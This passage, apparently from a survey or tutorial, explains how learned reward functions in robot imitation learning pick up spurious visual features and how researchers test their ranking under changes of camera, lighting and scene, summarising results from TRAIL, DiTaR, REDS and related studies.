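The researchers also recorded 25 more human demonstrations of lifting with the extra blocks and kept them out of training. A reward function that had learned to recognize lifting should score them about as highly as the original 100. The classifier from GAIL with early stopping gave the training demonstrations scores close to 1, but it scored the new ones below 0.5 and so classified them as the agent's. Under the reward formula from the first section, a frame with D = 0.99 gets a reward of 4.6 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.69. TRAIL's scores for the two sets stayed close together throughout training.

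The robot, camera and colours were the same in this test, and people were still doing the task. Even without a visual shift, new starting positions and small differences in movement made the classifier reject expert behaviour. A reward function with this fault would probably do no better in another room, though the experiment did not test this.

To test the worst case, Żołna and colleagues replaced the classifier with an "oracle" that gave every expert frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0, as a classifier would if it had found a perfect spurious feature. On the plain lifting task, agents still earned about half of TRAIL's return, probably because their training data included the demonstrations, so states resembling them could acquire some value. With the extra blocks, they earned less than 5. Agents trained using GAIL with early stopping earned about 30 on the same task,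 so that classifier had kept a little useful information.

The random image changes mentioned above are called data augmentation. During training, the researchers varied the images' brightness, contrast and colour saturation, cropped and rotated them, added noise, and sometimes removed one of the camera views. The best average returns in the first 12 hours of training were approximately as follows.

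| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | GAIL with early stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift, extra blocks | GAIL with early stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift, extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, neither augmentation nor TRAIL's constraint was enough on its own. The constraint may need augmentation because it applies only to certain frames, and without augmentation a network can memorise individual images from the rest of the episode. On the plain task, GAIL with early stopping did slightly better than TRAIL when both used augmentation, so the constraint added little there.

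### Constraining sets

TRAIL requires the designer to choose two *constraining sets*, one of expert frames and one of agent frames, that only spurious features can tell apart. These are the random episodes or early frames described in the first section. The classifier then maximises

L = G(s_E, s_A) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] × G(ŝ_E, ŝ_A).

G is the classifier's usual objective. The first term uses ordinary frames, and the second uses frames from the constraining sets, marked with a hat. The factor 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier labels at least half of the constraining frames correctly, and 0 otherwise. The second term therefore trains the classifier to mislabel constraining frames whenever it can tell the constraining sets apart.

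In the gripper example, the cube lies on the table at the start of every episode, so early expert frames are (−1, +2) and early agent frames are (−1, −2). With weights (1, 2), the classifier separates them perfectly, which activates the second term. This term moves the weights in the direction (+0.04, −0.11), exactly cancelling the drift calculated earlier for an agent that always lifts. If the agent still fails in some frames, the net update raises the weight on the cube and lowers the weight on the gripper.

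The switch is necessary because the reversed term has no upper limit. Without the switch, the classifier could keep increasing its objective by labelling early expert frames as the agent's with more and more confidence, and it would then learn the same spurious association with the opposite sign.

TRAIL reached expert-level performance on four tasks without deliberately added visual differences (lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block). GAIL with early stopping did worse on every task and failed completely at insertion. An agent trained on the true reward, with the same demonstrations in its data, solved only lifting. Its reward was zero until it completed the task, so it received little guidance along the way, whereas a good classifier also rewards partial progress.

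On the hardest version of lifting, with both the recoloured gripper and the extra blocks, constraining sets made from early frames and from random behaviour worked about equally well, while GAIL failed to learn the task. The researchers used the first ten frames for every task. In two tasks where they varied the number, one to 20 frames worked well, and performance gradually declined beyond that.

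The designer doesn't have to list the spurious features, but someone must know which frames carry no information about the task. Suppose the human operators began recording only after they had moved the gripper above the cube. The early frames would then differ in a way relevant to the task, and the constraint would train the classifier to ignore whether the gripper had reached the cube. Later frames would also differ more and more in relevant ways, which may explain why performance fell when the sets included more of them.

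The method can also miss irrelevant features that appear only later in an episode. A gripper stays the same colour throughout the episode, but a shadow that falls on the table only when the arm is raised would not appear in the early frames. Żołna and colleagues accept that suitable sets could be hard or impossible to construct when the differences change over time. They also say that sets covering only some of the irrelevant differences still help.

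Results were more mixed when Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the constraint to stored episodes, without collecting new data from an agent. On a sliding task, it raised the average return from 173 to 224. On stacking a banana, it lowered the return from 232 to 178, below the 208 from giving every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every other frame 0. The constraint may have helped less because the demonstrations were a random selection of the successful stored episodes, so there was no consistent visual difference in the scene to remove.

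Another correction, which allows for successes among the unlabelled episodes, did better than no correction on both tasks, scoring 214 and 257. Some of the harm in this setting may therefore have come from mislabelled good behaviour. Actor early stopping addresses that problem in live training, while constraining sets address it only indirectly.

### Demonstrations from several sources under one label

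Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) give a causal account of discriminator training that divides the discriminator's input into causal features, which determine whether a step is expert-level, and spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but not beyond it. The discriminator uses both kinds to estimate the ratio of expert to agent frequencies, so the reward can come to depend on the spurious ones.

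Their example is a classifier that tells cows from camels mainly by the landscape behind them. A camera operator trying to improve the classifier's score might end up filming scenery with no animal in it. A policy can likewise move towards spurious features it can control. This changes its frames again, which changes the data for the next round of classifier training. The agent in the gripper example could not do this because it had no way to change its colour.

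Spurious features can also come from the expert data itself. Developers often combine demonstrations from several people, laboratories or robots and label all of them "expert". *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) shows the effect in a grid world where the task is to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts take different routes and contribute 40, 10 and 1 demonstrations (a figure caption gives 400, 25 and 3). A standard method that pools the demonstrations overfits to the recorded paths and partly fails to recover a meaningful reward. The learned reward depends on how often each route was demonstrated, even though every route reaches the goal.

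The same can happen with images. Suppose one laboratory records 40 demonstrations at a wooden table and another records 10 at a white one, and the agent divides its time equally between the two tables. Even if the agent performs the task exactly as the experts do, the ideal ratio p_E/p_A is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 at the wooden table and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 at the white one, which gives rewards of log 2.6 = 0.96 and log 1.4 = 0.34. Identical behaviour receives almost three times as much reward at the wooden table only because more of the demonstrations were recorded there, so an agent that could choose its table would be rewarded for moving to the wooden one.

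Both works explain this using a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Once its value is known, information about one cause is also information about the other. If a lawn is wet, for example, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely. In the pooled data, the spurious feature is the collider, and its two causes are the source of a recording and whether the behaviour is expert-level. A classifier that uses the feature therefore links the source to the label, even though the source does not affect how well the task was done.

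Leaving out the expert's actions can also make the reward depend on irrelevant features. The next state depends on the action, and the action depends on which expert is acting, so a classifier given only states can learn to recognize that expert's habits. This applies to image demonstrations, which contain no motor commands.

A causal invariance penalty uses a record of each demonstration's source to favor features that predict the label equally well in every source. The evidence for the causal account is weaker than the evidence from the seeded experiment. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tested the penalty on coordinates and simulated joint measurements and left images to future work. In 2023 they reported large gains from it during adversarial training, but in 2024 Ovinnikov and colleagues found no significant effect at that stage. The penalty did help when they used the finished reward to train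 a new policy under altered physics. On one robot, a general penalty for abrupt changes in the reward helped as much, so an improvement doesn't by itself prove that pooling the sources made the reward depend on irrelevant features.

### What later experiments add

The most systematic test of irrelevant features used lists of numbers instead of images. In *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021) added 8 or 16 meaningless binary digits to the description of each state and kept them fixed throughout each episode. The agent could encounter any pattern of digits, but the expert data contained only some of them. With 8 digits there are 256 patterns, so if the 1,000 demonstrations include only ten, the agent mostly works with patterns that no expert had. An unseen pattern is like the background of a room where nobody recorded a demonstration.

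By that point, an adversarial method's performance had dropped significantly, even with a penalty that keeps the classifier's output from changing too steeply. With 16 digits, the drop was larger and began at 100 patterns. Restricting how much information the classifier could use did not remove the sensitivity either.

Jaegle and colleagues trace the problem to the ratio that the classifier estimates. For a pair of consecutive states, it splits into two parts:

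log [p_E(x, x′) / p_A(x, x′)] = log [p_E(x′ | x) / p_A(x′ | x)] + log [p_E(x) / p_A(x)].

The first part compares how likely the expert and the agent are to make a given move from state x, and the second compares how often they are in x. If x contains a pattern that never appears in the expert data, the second part becomes very negative, however good the move was. Suppose a good move is three times as likely for the expert as for the agent, a bad move is a seventh as likely, and the state is a thousandth as common in the expert's data as in the agent's. Multiplying these gives a ratio of 0.003 for the good move and 0.00014 for the bad one. Since the reward is log(1 + ratio), both moves get a reward close to zero.

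An alternative method trains separate models to predict the expert's and the agent's next states, and uses only the expert model for the reward. It generally kept working with as few as ten patterns, except on one humanoid task with 16 digits. Applying it to images would require larger and more complex predictive models.

*SeMAIL* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an image-based car-racing game, an adversarial method reached high returns early in training and then declined. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the classifier picking up irrelevant parts of the image. The drift would produce this rise and fall, but they did not run a control like the seeded blocks to rule out other causes.

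Wan and colleagues also gave the expert and the agent different driving videos as backgrounds in three movement tasks. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and the expert 1, the same adversarial method scored only 0.16, 0.17 and 0.02. In one task, they found that the classifier gave the agent's behaviour a near-zero probability of being the expert's. A second method, which used data augmentation, scored no higher than 0.19 on any task. They add that earlier remedies, including TRAIL's use of initial frames, deal only with distractors that stay still. Their own method separates the parts of the image that respond to the agent's actions from those that don't.

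Most of these later studies used trained agents as experts, whereas Żołna and colleagues used people. This could matter because *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), which compared more than 500,000 trained agents, found that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones. Methods that perform well with artificial demonstrations may perform poorly with human demonstrations.

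*PDM* (2026), a paper on legged robots, reports that the classifier can become overconfident and often relies on features other than those needed to follow the reference movement. If the classifier becomes too strong, it gives the policy rewards so small that noise can obscure them.

However, a weak classifier does not guarantee a good reward. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game with a peg and a ball, the classifier was right only 55 to 60% of the time, and its loss stayed at about 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing. Training looked stable, but the agent played poorly. The classifier had learned that expert players keep the peg near the ball, which is relevant but far from enough to play well. It may also have distinguished the expert from the agent by the size of their actions alone. *TAD* (2026), which trains policies that act on images and instructions, also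 warns that classifier accuracy and task success can diverge. Accuracy near 50% can mean that the agent resembles the expert, or that the classifier has failed to learn what makes the expert good.

Many newer reward models avoid this drift because developers train them once on large collections of successes and failures, rather than against an improving agent. But they can still depend on appearance. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that reward models built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, give more accurate scores than earlier ones but can fail when a scene's appearance changes and its meaning stays the same.

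## Testing a reward function on altered images

A developer can find out what a reward function responds to by changing the images it scores, but the result is easy to misread if all the images show good behaviour. In this invented example, two reward functions both score a video of a successful lift of the cube at 9 and a video of a failed attempt at 3. The developer then changes the lamp and renders the same two videos again.

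| Video | Original light, both functions | New light, function A | New light, function B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Failed attempt | 3 | 1 | 6 |

A test that used only the lift would show the same 44% fall for both functions, even though function A still ranks the lift first and function B now scores the failure higher. A test can detect this reversal only if it includes both better and worse behaviour in the altered images. Comparing expert videos with altered copies of themselves measures how much the scores change, but not whether the ranking changes. Detecting a loss of information requires less. The successive stages of one episode can be enough, because an informative score should still change when the cube leaves the table.

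### Finding which pixels matter

Researchers often check a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. If the policy fails, they may not know whether the reward was wrong or the training went badly. Michaud and colleagues therefore used interpretability methods to examine reward networks directly, which to their knowledge nobody had done before 2020. They trained the networks on the true rewards that an expert policy earned rather than on human judgements, so noisy labels cannot explain the faults they found.

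Michaud and colleagues used three methods. Gradient saliency measures how much the score would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter. For the two-feature classifier in the gripper example, the same calculation on the logit gives the weights, 1 for the cube and 2 for the gripper. In a deep network, the values differ from image to image and describe only the effects of tiny changes. To make an occlusion map, the researcher blurs one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score moves. This works better when objects cover many pixels and no single pixel matters much. For a counterfactual test, the researcher builds an image by hand to check a specific guess. Michaud and colleagues recommend the first two for generating guesses and the third for testing them.

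The researchers used this method to discover what the network in the grid game had learned. The network received one image from before each move and one from after. The agent covers the goal block when it arrives, so to apply the true rule, the network would have had to find the block in the first image and then check the agent's position in the second. But the gradients were much larger in the second image than in the first. The researchers guessed that the network only checked whether a goal block was still visible, and tests with the hand-made images described earlier confirmed this.

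The gradients measured only what could change the score, while the hand-made images tested whether the reward function ranked scenes correctly. It gave a higher score to a scene in which the agent had achieved nothing than to one in which the agent had reached a goal. Simulators now make such tests easier to run on robot video. *CriticHack* (2026) re-renders episodes with some objects returned to their starting positions and scores them again.

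### A reward that depended on the score display

Michaud and colleagues also trained networks to predict, from the last four frames of an Atari game, whether the player had just scored. The occlusion maps showed that the ball's position mattered most in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, and that the score display mattered most in the submarine game Seaquest. The results differed because Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment of the reward, so the network only had to detect that some pixels had changed. Breakout updates it one step later, too late to be useful.

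When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same, but the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. The noise is evidence that the Seaquest scores had shifted and lost information, and a developer might have concluded that the reward was now useless. The researchers then trained new policies with and without the display, using reward networks trained only on images that included it.

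| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

In Seaquest, removing the display reduced the return of the policy trained on the learned reward by 24%. The return of the policy trained on the true reward fell by 47%, even though the true reward doesn't depend on the display. Something other than the reward must have caused that drop, perhaps the display's removal from the policies' own images or variation between training runs. The learned-reward policy's return rose from 41% to 58% of the true-reward policy's. That relative improvement may be chance, since the table has only one return per condition and no measure of spread, but the returns don't suggest that the noisier reward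 did more damage.

Michaud and colleagues warn that saliency methods treat all changes in the score as equally important. Rescaling every score is harmless, but swapping the scores of the best and second-best states can change the policy substantially. A map of sensitive pixels will therefore flag many harmless changes. They also warn that the methods can miss real faults and give engineers a false sense of security.

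### Ranked episodes from unseen game levels

*Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, a project by Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers, was an early attempt to test order directly. They used Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. In each of four games, they recorded 2,000 episodes, each on a different level, using agents saved at different stages of training so that the quality of play varied. They set aside 1,500 episodes for training and 500 for testing, then trained reward functions on between 9 and 1,000 episodes with Brown and colleagues' ranking method, repeating each setting five times.

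They measured the correlation between learned and true rewards, and accuracy, which is how often the reward function identified which of two short clips came from the better episode. Accuracy was decent, but the correlations were erratic and sometimes strongly negative. The two measures can disagree because correlation gives more weight to large differences. Suppose five episodes have true returns of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and a reward function scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. The reward function orders six of the ten pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.6, but the correlation is −0.6 because the best episode gets the lowest score.

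Plots of the learned reward over time suggested a cause. The functions gave negative rewards early in an episode and higher rewards later, whatever the agent was doing. In many games a player who survives longer also scores more, so a function that gives higher rewards to later frames can rank episodes fairly well even if nothing else about the play affects its output. The team wasn't sure how a network could distinguish early frames from late ones on levels it had never seen. They suspected it used the backgrounds, since Procgen draws these from a fixed collection, but had not yet tested this by removing them.

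Training on the true reward of each clip worked much better than training on the ranking of whole episodes. One fault remained in Fruitbot, where the player should eat fruit and avoid other food. The learned reward rose when the agent ate fruit but did not fall when it ate other food. Adding more low-quality episodes did not help.

The negative correlations on unseen levels are evidence that the learned reward ranked episodes in reverse order. However, the new levels used the same artwork, so the visual shift was mild, and the training episodes were not scored alongside the unseen ones in a way that would isolate the shift's effect. The write-up is also an unfinished draft that gives no figures for the correlations, and the team could not rule out a programming error. Their attempts to train new policies on these rewards went very badly.

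### How far the scores of expert videos move

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, altered expert videos from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, and from real robots. They shifted the camera, turned it by 8 degrees, or heavily changed the lighting, but kept the behaviour the same. The table shows how much the reward changed, as a percentage of the reward for the original video.

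| Change | Videos | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera shifted | Simulated | 24.3 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| Camera turned 8° | Simulated | 28.3 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 55.0 |
| Lighting | Simulated | 19.4 | 39.3 | 49.7 | 30.1 |
| Camera shifted | Real | 4.2 | 32.3 | 10.2 | 60.8 |
| Camera turned 8° | Real | 4.3 | 34.7 | 16.1 | 30.0 |
| Lighting | Real | 1.6 | 21.0 | 29.5 | 10.2 |

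DiTaR is the researchers' own method, which tries to separate task-relevant changes from the rest of the video. VIPER rewards videos that a prediction model trained on expert behaviour finds likely, Diffusion Reward uses the uncertainty of a video-generating model, and ReWiND predicts progress towards the goal. DiTaR's reward changed least in every row. But 95% of its training data was real robot video from several large collections with varied cameras, while the other three learned from expert videos of the simulated tasks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of DiTaR's advantage comes from the method rather than the data.

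The percentages also depend on each method's zero point. A rise in reward from 1 to 1.5 is a 50% change. Adding 9 to every reward makes it a rise from 10 to 10.5, or 5%, but doesn't change the best policy when episodes have equal length. DiTaR's reward is the difference between two scores taken a few frames apart, so anything a new camera adds equally to both scores cancels out.

In one button-pressing video, a slight camera zoom changed the average reward by 314.1% for VIPER, 42.2% for ReWiND, 33.5% for Diffusion Reward and 1.4% for DiTaR. ReWiND's reward was lower after the zoom but still rose as the arm approached the button. The average reward can therefore change a lot while the ranking of frames by reward stays largely the same.

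On ManiSkill, another set of simulated tasks, Li and colleagues turned the camera further. ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's with a 4-degree turn and 10.7 times as much with a 24-degree turn. When they rendered the same episodes from a second camera, ReWiND's reward changed by 18.5% and DiTaR's by 3.2%.

Every video in these tests shows an expert, so the tests can only measure how much altering the images changes the scores. How much change is safe depends on the gap between the scores for good and bad behaviour. If no score changes by more than δ, two episodes whose original scores differ by more than 2δ keep their order. For example, if a successful lift scores 9 and a failure scores 3, the lift will still score higher as long as each score changes by less than 3 points. The average change over expert videos doesn't provide such a limit, because it leaves out failures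 and can hide a few large changes.

Li and colleagues also scrambled the order of the frames, which shows how strongly the same rewards react to something that should matter.

| Method | Videos | Camera turned 8° (size of change) | Chunks of video shuffled (signed change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | Simulated | 28.3 | −28.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | Simulated | 44.7 | +0.5 |
| VIPER | Simulated | 40.9 | −9.3 |
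| ReWiND | Simulated | 55.0 | −15.9 |
| DiTaR | Real | 4.3 | −7.0 |
| Diffusion Reward | Real | 34.7 | −1.6 |
| VIPER | Real | 16.1 | −11.8 |
| ReWiND | Real | 30.0 | +19.1 |

On simulated videos, a small turn of the camera changed even DiTaR's reward about as much as shuffling segments of the task did. For the other three methods, the camera turn changed the reward far more than the shuffling. On real videos, ReWiND gave the shuffled versions a higher average reward than the originals, so it ranked them wrongly even without a visual shift. In a further test on 16 real videos, duplicated frames that showed no progress raised the reward by 5.3% for VIPER and 6.8% for Diffusion Reward but lowered DiTaR's by 26.4%. Scrambled videos are only a stand-in for failures, though, because no robot could produce some of those sequences.

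### Whether the score still follows progress

Many reward functions for robots now build on CLIP, a network that converts images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and places matching images and descriptions close together. The reward is the similarity between the current image and an instruction such as "press the button". In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted CLIP's embeddings of images from five Meta-World tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints. The embeddings grouped by viewpoint rather than by task.

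They then tested how this affects the reward. As a simulated arm carried out a task correctly, they switched to a random camera every five steps. The CLIP reward fluctuated drastically with each switch, while the reward from a version they had fine-tuned to ignore the viewpoint kept following the arm's progress. If switching cameras makes a later frame score lower than an earlier one, the reward no longer ranks the stages of the task in order, and an agent could gain more from a change of camera than from moving towards the button. The test included no failed episodes, so it cannot show how either reward ranks success against failure.

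Moving from simulation to reality changes many visual features at once. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict which of two moments in a task has the higher true reward. The network used image features from a compact version of DINOv3, a pre-trained vision network that they left unchanged. Their data came from simulators and included expert and random behaviour seen from several cameras. One task was to pick up a cube in a simulated copy of their laboratory. They then recorded experts doing this task with the physical robot and plotted the predicted rewards.

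The curves looked sensible, and Krack and colleagues conclude that the model had not overfitted to individual pixels. But they had no true rewards for the physical robot, so they could judge the curves only by eye, and they scored only expert episodes. The result suggests that the score kept some information about progress, but the model might still, for example, score a slipping grip above a firm one. Even in simulation, it could not identify the exact frame in which an object left the gripper.

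A steadily rising reward curve is also an imperfect standard for judging a reward function. In a simulated drawer task that the model had not seen in training, the expert moved the arm away from the drawer before closing it. The predicted reward fell as the arm moved away and peaked when the drawer closed. Krack and colleagues point out that a reward learned from the order of the expert's frames would have encouraged moving away. That reward would have produced a smoother curve on this video but taught an agent an unnecessary movement.

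For simulated tasks, where they knew the true reward, the researchers could measure order using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if equal numbers of pairs are in the right and wrong order, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. For the unseen task of closing a drawer, tau fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and accuracy on pairs drawn from different episodes fell from 0.93 to 0.51, close to guessing. The predictions became less informative because the task was new, not because its appearance had changed. Krack and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the true reward, which is almost always zero during random behaviour in this task, while the model's predictions keep varying. On expert episodes alone,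 tau was still 0.72.

### Training agents in scenes that look different

If an agent with no other reward learns a task from a reward function in altered scenes, the function must still have ranked success above most of what the agent tried. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, recommend testing a reward function by training new policies on it, because a policy trained alongside the reward function may do well even if that function could not train another policy from scratch.

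Zhou and colleagues trained new agents on two Meta-World tasks with the camera in three different positions. Agents trained with the fine-tuned reward reached high success rates in all three positions. They also tested the reward in Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and style of graphics. Agents again did well without further fine-tuning of the vision model, while those trained with the original CLIP version of the reward did much worse.

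These agents received the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers rather than images, so changing the camera affected only the learned reward. This avoids a problem in the Seaquest experiment, where removing the display changed the input to both the policy and the reward function. However, the agents also received a true reward whenever they completed the task. Their success therefore shows that the learned reward was useful, or at least did little harm, but not that it would have ranked success correctly by itself.

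In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) tested a reward function called REDS, which identifies the current step of a task and then scores progress within it. They trained it only on the original Meta-World scenes, then used it to train agents in versions with different lighting and table positions. The agents learned the task effectively. Random changes to colour and position in the training images may have helped.

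REDS also transferred between robots. After training on videos of one robot arm, the Panda, it scored a video of another, the Sawyer, taking an umbrella out of a stand. The reward rose as the umbrella came out, which again tests progress within one successful episode. Agents controlling the Sawyer could then learn from the same reward. These results are good evidence that a reward can remain usable after a moderate visual shift. Kim and colleagues expect more difficulty with large changes to the background or camera angle, which this experiment did not include.

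An agent's success rate is also only indirect evidence of how well the reward function ranks episodes. The reward function might rank two kinds of failure in the wrong order, but the agent would still learn if it never needed to choose between them. The agent might also fail because it explores too little, even if the reward function ranks every episode correctly.

### Scoring good and bad behaviour side by side

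In *FoMo rewards*, Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) compared correct robot videos with several kinds of wrong ones. Their reward is the log-probability that a language model assigns to the instruction after receiving the video, so values closer to zero are better. They used three methods to train a small network that connects a vision model to the language model. The simplest used only correct videos. A contrastive method also trained the network to give low scores to videos that were reversed or that repeated a single frame.

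The results below are averages over thousands of videos from two simulated tasks.

| Video | Put object in container, simplest training | Put object in container, contrastive training | Rotate object, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −4.56 | −6.55 | −4.65 |
| Played backwards | −5.72 | −32.30 | −4.61 |
| One frame repeated throughout | −7.16 | −19.33 | −4.68 |
| One frame replaced from another video | −15.21 | −19.21 | −10.26 |
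| An entirely different video | −37.85 | −34.81 | −33.98 |

With the simplest training, one foreign frame lowered the score much more than playing the whole video backwards, which would show the object coming out of the container. Lubana and colleagues attribute the similar scores for correct and altered videos to shortcuts, such as using a video's length to guess its task. Contrastive training widened the gap between these scores, though it had used the same kinds of reversed and frozen videos as the test. On the rotation task, contrastive training made almost no difference, and the reversed video scored very slightly higher than the correct one.

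This directly tests whether the reward function ranks correct videos above wrong ones, but all the videos came from the same simulated setting. It also compares averages, so it does not show how often an individual wrong video outranks a correct one.

When the true reward is available, researchers can also compare whole reward functions using a distance called EPIC, which Michaud and colleagues suggested as a better starting point than saliency. It first removes differences that come only from potential shaping, described earlier, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards:

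distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Two rewards that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant have a distance of 0. Unrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71, and a reward and its negative have a distance of 1. The distance therefore distinguishes scores that were only shifted or rescaled, which is harmless, from scores that have lost their information or reversed their order.

Kim and colleagues calculated EPIC distances on new episodes from four Meta-World tasks. REDS scored between 0.47 and 0.54, corresponding to correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with the true reward. The discriminator reward from Żołna, Novikov and colleagues' offline method scored between 0.70 and 0.71, a correlation near zero, so it was uninformative on new episodes in its own setting even without a change in appearance. REDS scored 0.07 on a real furniture-assembly task, but Kim and colleagues measured that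 distance against human labels of the current step, the same kind of label REDS had learned to reproduce.

Liang and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to directly measuring reversal under visual shift. They tested their reward model, Robometer, on videos with robots, camera positions and scenes that were not in its training data. The videos for each task included failures, partial successes and successes, and they checked whether the final rewards put them in that order. Robometer had a Kendall's tau of 0.66, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for two versions of a competing model, RoboReward. If there were no ties, Robometer ordered 83% of pairs correctly and the other two about 75% and 74%.

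Current reward models can rank most pairs correctly in unfamiliar settings, but they still get a substantial minority wrong or tied. The robot, the camera and the scene all changed together, and a model may fail to recognise some failures even in a familiar room, so tau on the new videos alone cannot show which errors the change in appearance caused. To find out, researchers would have to score the same successes and failures before and after a single visual change and count the pairs that switch order. A simulator could do this by replaying recorded states under a new lamp or from a new camera, so that any switch must come from the image.

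## How far poor features are the cause

Replaying recorded states under a new lamp can show that a change in appearance reverses a ranking, but not which part of the reward function causes the reversal. Most reward functions for images use an encoder to turn the image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and a second part to compute the reward from those numbers. A common explanation for failures in new scenes is a poor representation. Li and colleagues, whose DiTaR reward changed least in the tests with altered videos, argue that most video-based rewards rely on representations that mix changes in the task with changes in the camera, lighting and background, so the reward can change with either.

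The earlier tablecloth and gripper examples suggest that poor features are only part of the cause. With the pale cloth, the representation was at fault because it mixed the lift with the background. In the gripper example, the representation kept the cube and the gripper apart, but the ranking still reversed. A reward function therefore needs a representation that separates the task from its appearance, and it also has to give the appearance little or no weight.

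### What would count as evidence

To test this explanation, researchers would change the features and keep the demonstrations, training objective and optimiser the same. They would also have to measure each reward function in both domains, for example by the share of episode pairs it puts in the right order.

| Features | Source | Target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| New, version A | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
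| New, version B | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

Version A removes 80% of the loss caused by changing domains (0.16 of 0.20). Version B performs better than the old features in both domains, but it loses just as much as they did when the domain changes. The two versions perform about equally well in the target domain, so results from that domain alone would not show this difference.

Learned features are hard to change in isolation. Replacing an encoder with one trained on a different video collection changes the data too, because the new encoder contains information from that collection. The training objective also influences which features a network learns.

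The shares of a failure due to different causes need not add up to 100%. In the gripper example, either deleting the gripper feature or adding one expert frame with a light gripper removes the whole reversal. The reversal needs both the feature and the gap in the data, so each accounts for all of it. An experiment can only measure how much of a failure disappears when one cause changes and the others stay the same.

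### Separating relevant from irrelevant changes in a video

Li and colleagues came close to such a test when they replaced DiTaR's features and left most of the method unchanged. DiTaR starts with a fixed, pre-trained video encoder, which compresses a five-frame clip into two sets of numbers, V₀ for the start of the clip and V₁ for what follows.

In the first stage of training, a new encoder compresses the clip into a small code, z_irr. A decoder then has to rebuild V₁ from V₀, this code and the written instruction, such as "press the button". Because the decoder already has the instruction, the code is most useful if it carries visual information that the instruction leaves out. In the second stage, Li and colleagues freeze both networks, take the instruction away from the decoder and put a second code, z_rel, in its place. Training now adjusts only the encoder that produces z_rel, which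 has to recover from the video what the instruction had supplied. Both stages minimise

‖V̂₁ − V₁‖²/d + β·KL,

where V̂₁ is the rebuilt version of V₁, d is the number of values in it, and KL is a penalty that limits how much information the code can carry. Without this penalty, z_irr could simply copy V₁ and leave nothing for z_rel to add.

Nothing in this objective refers to cameras or lamps, so it encourages the separation but doesn't guarantee it. The instruction also stays the same throughout an episode. "Lift the cube" doesn't specify how far the cube rises in these five frames, so some of that movement may end up in z_irr, the code the method treats as irrelevant.

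To calculate the reward, a second network learns how z_rel normally develops during a task. It receives the previous five frames, the instruction and a noisy copy of the current z_rel, and tries to restore the original. If its average squared error is e, the clip's score is φ = exp(−e), and the reward is the change in score over four frames:

r_t = φ_t − φ_{t−4}.

If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the score rises from 0.61 to 0.82, and the reward is the difference, 0.21. The features of the previous five frames come directly from the fixed video encoder, without appearance being separated out, so it can still influence the reward through these frames.

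For the ablation, Li and colleagues replaced z_rel with a code from a simpler encoder, trained in a single stage to rebuild the video without the instruction. They retrained the second network on the new codes, leaving its settings, the reward formula and the policy training unchanged. The table shows results on 12 Meta-World tasks. Every agent also received a true reward for completing the task and a bonus for exploring.

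| Learned reward | Average final success | Tasks with at least 80% success | Share of training budget needed to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 6 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Simpler code | 67.2% | 7 of 12 | 0.46 |
| DiTaR | 94.3% | 11 of 12 | 0.24 |

The learned reward adds 37.5 percentage points with DiTaR's code but only 10.4 with the simpler code. This is good evidence that the features matter, but the ablation removes both the two-stage separation and the use of language in training the features. Training an encoder in one stage with access to the instruction would show which mattered more.

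The ablation also includes no visual shift. Li and colleagues trained and tested the agents in ordinary scenes, and ran their camera and lighting tests only on the full version of DiTaR. In the terms of the invented table above, they measured both the old and new features in the source domain, but only the new ones in the target domain.

Other parts of the method also mattered when the features stayed the same. Without the previous five frames, agents made little progress at pulling a handle. When the reward was the score φ itself instead of the change in φ, agents learned more slowly on several tasks.

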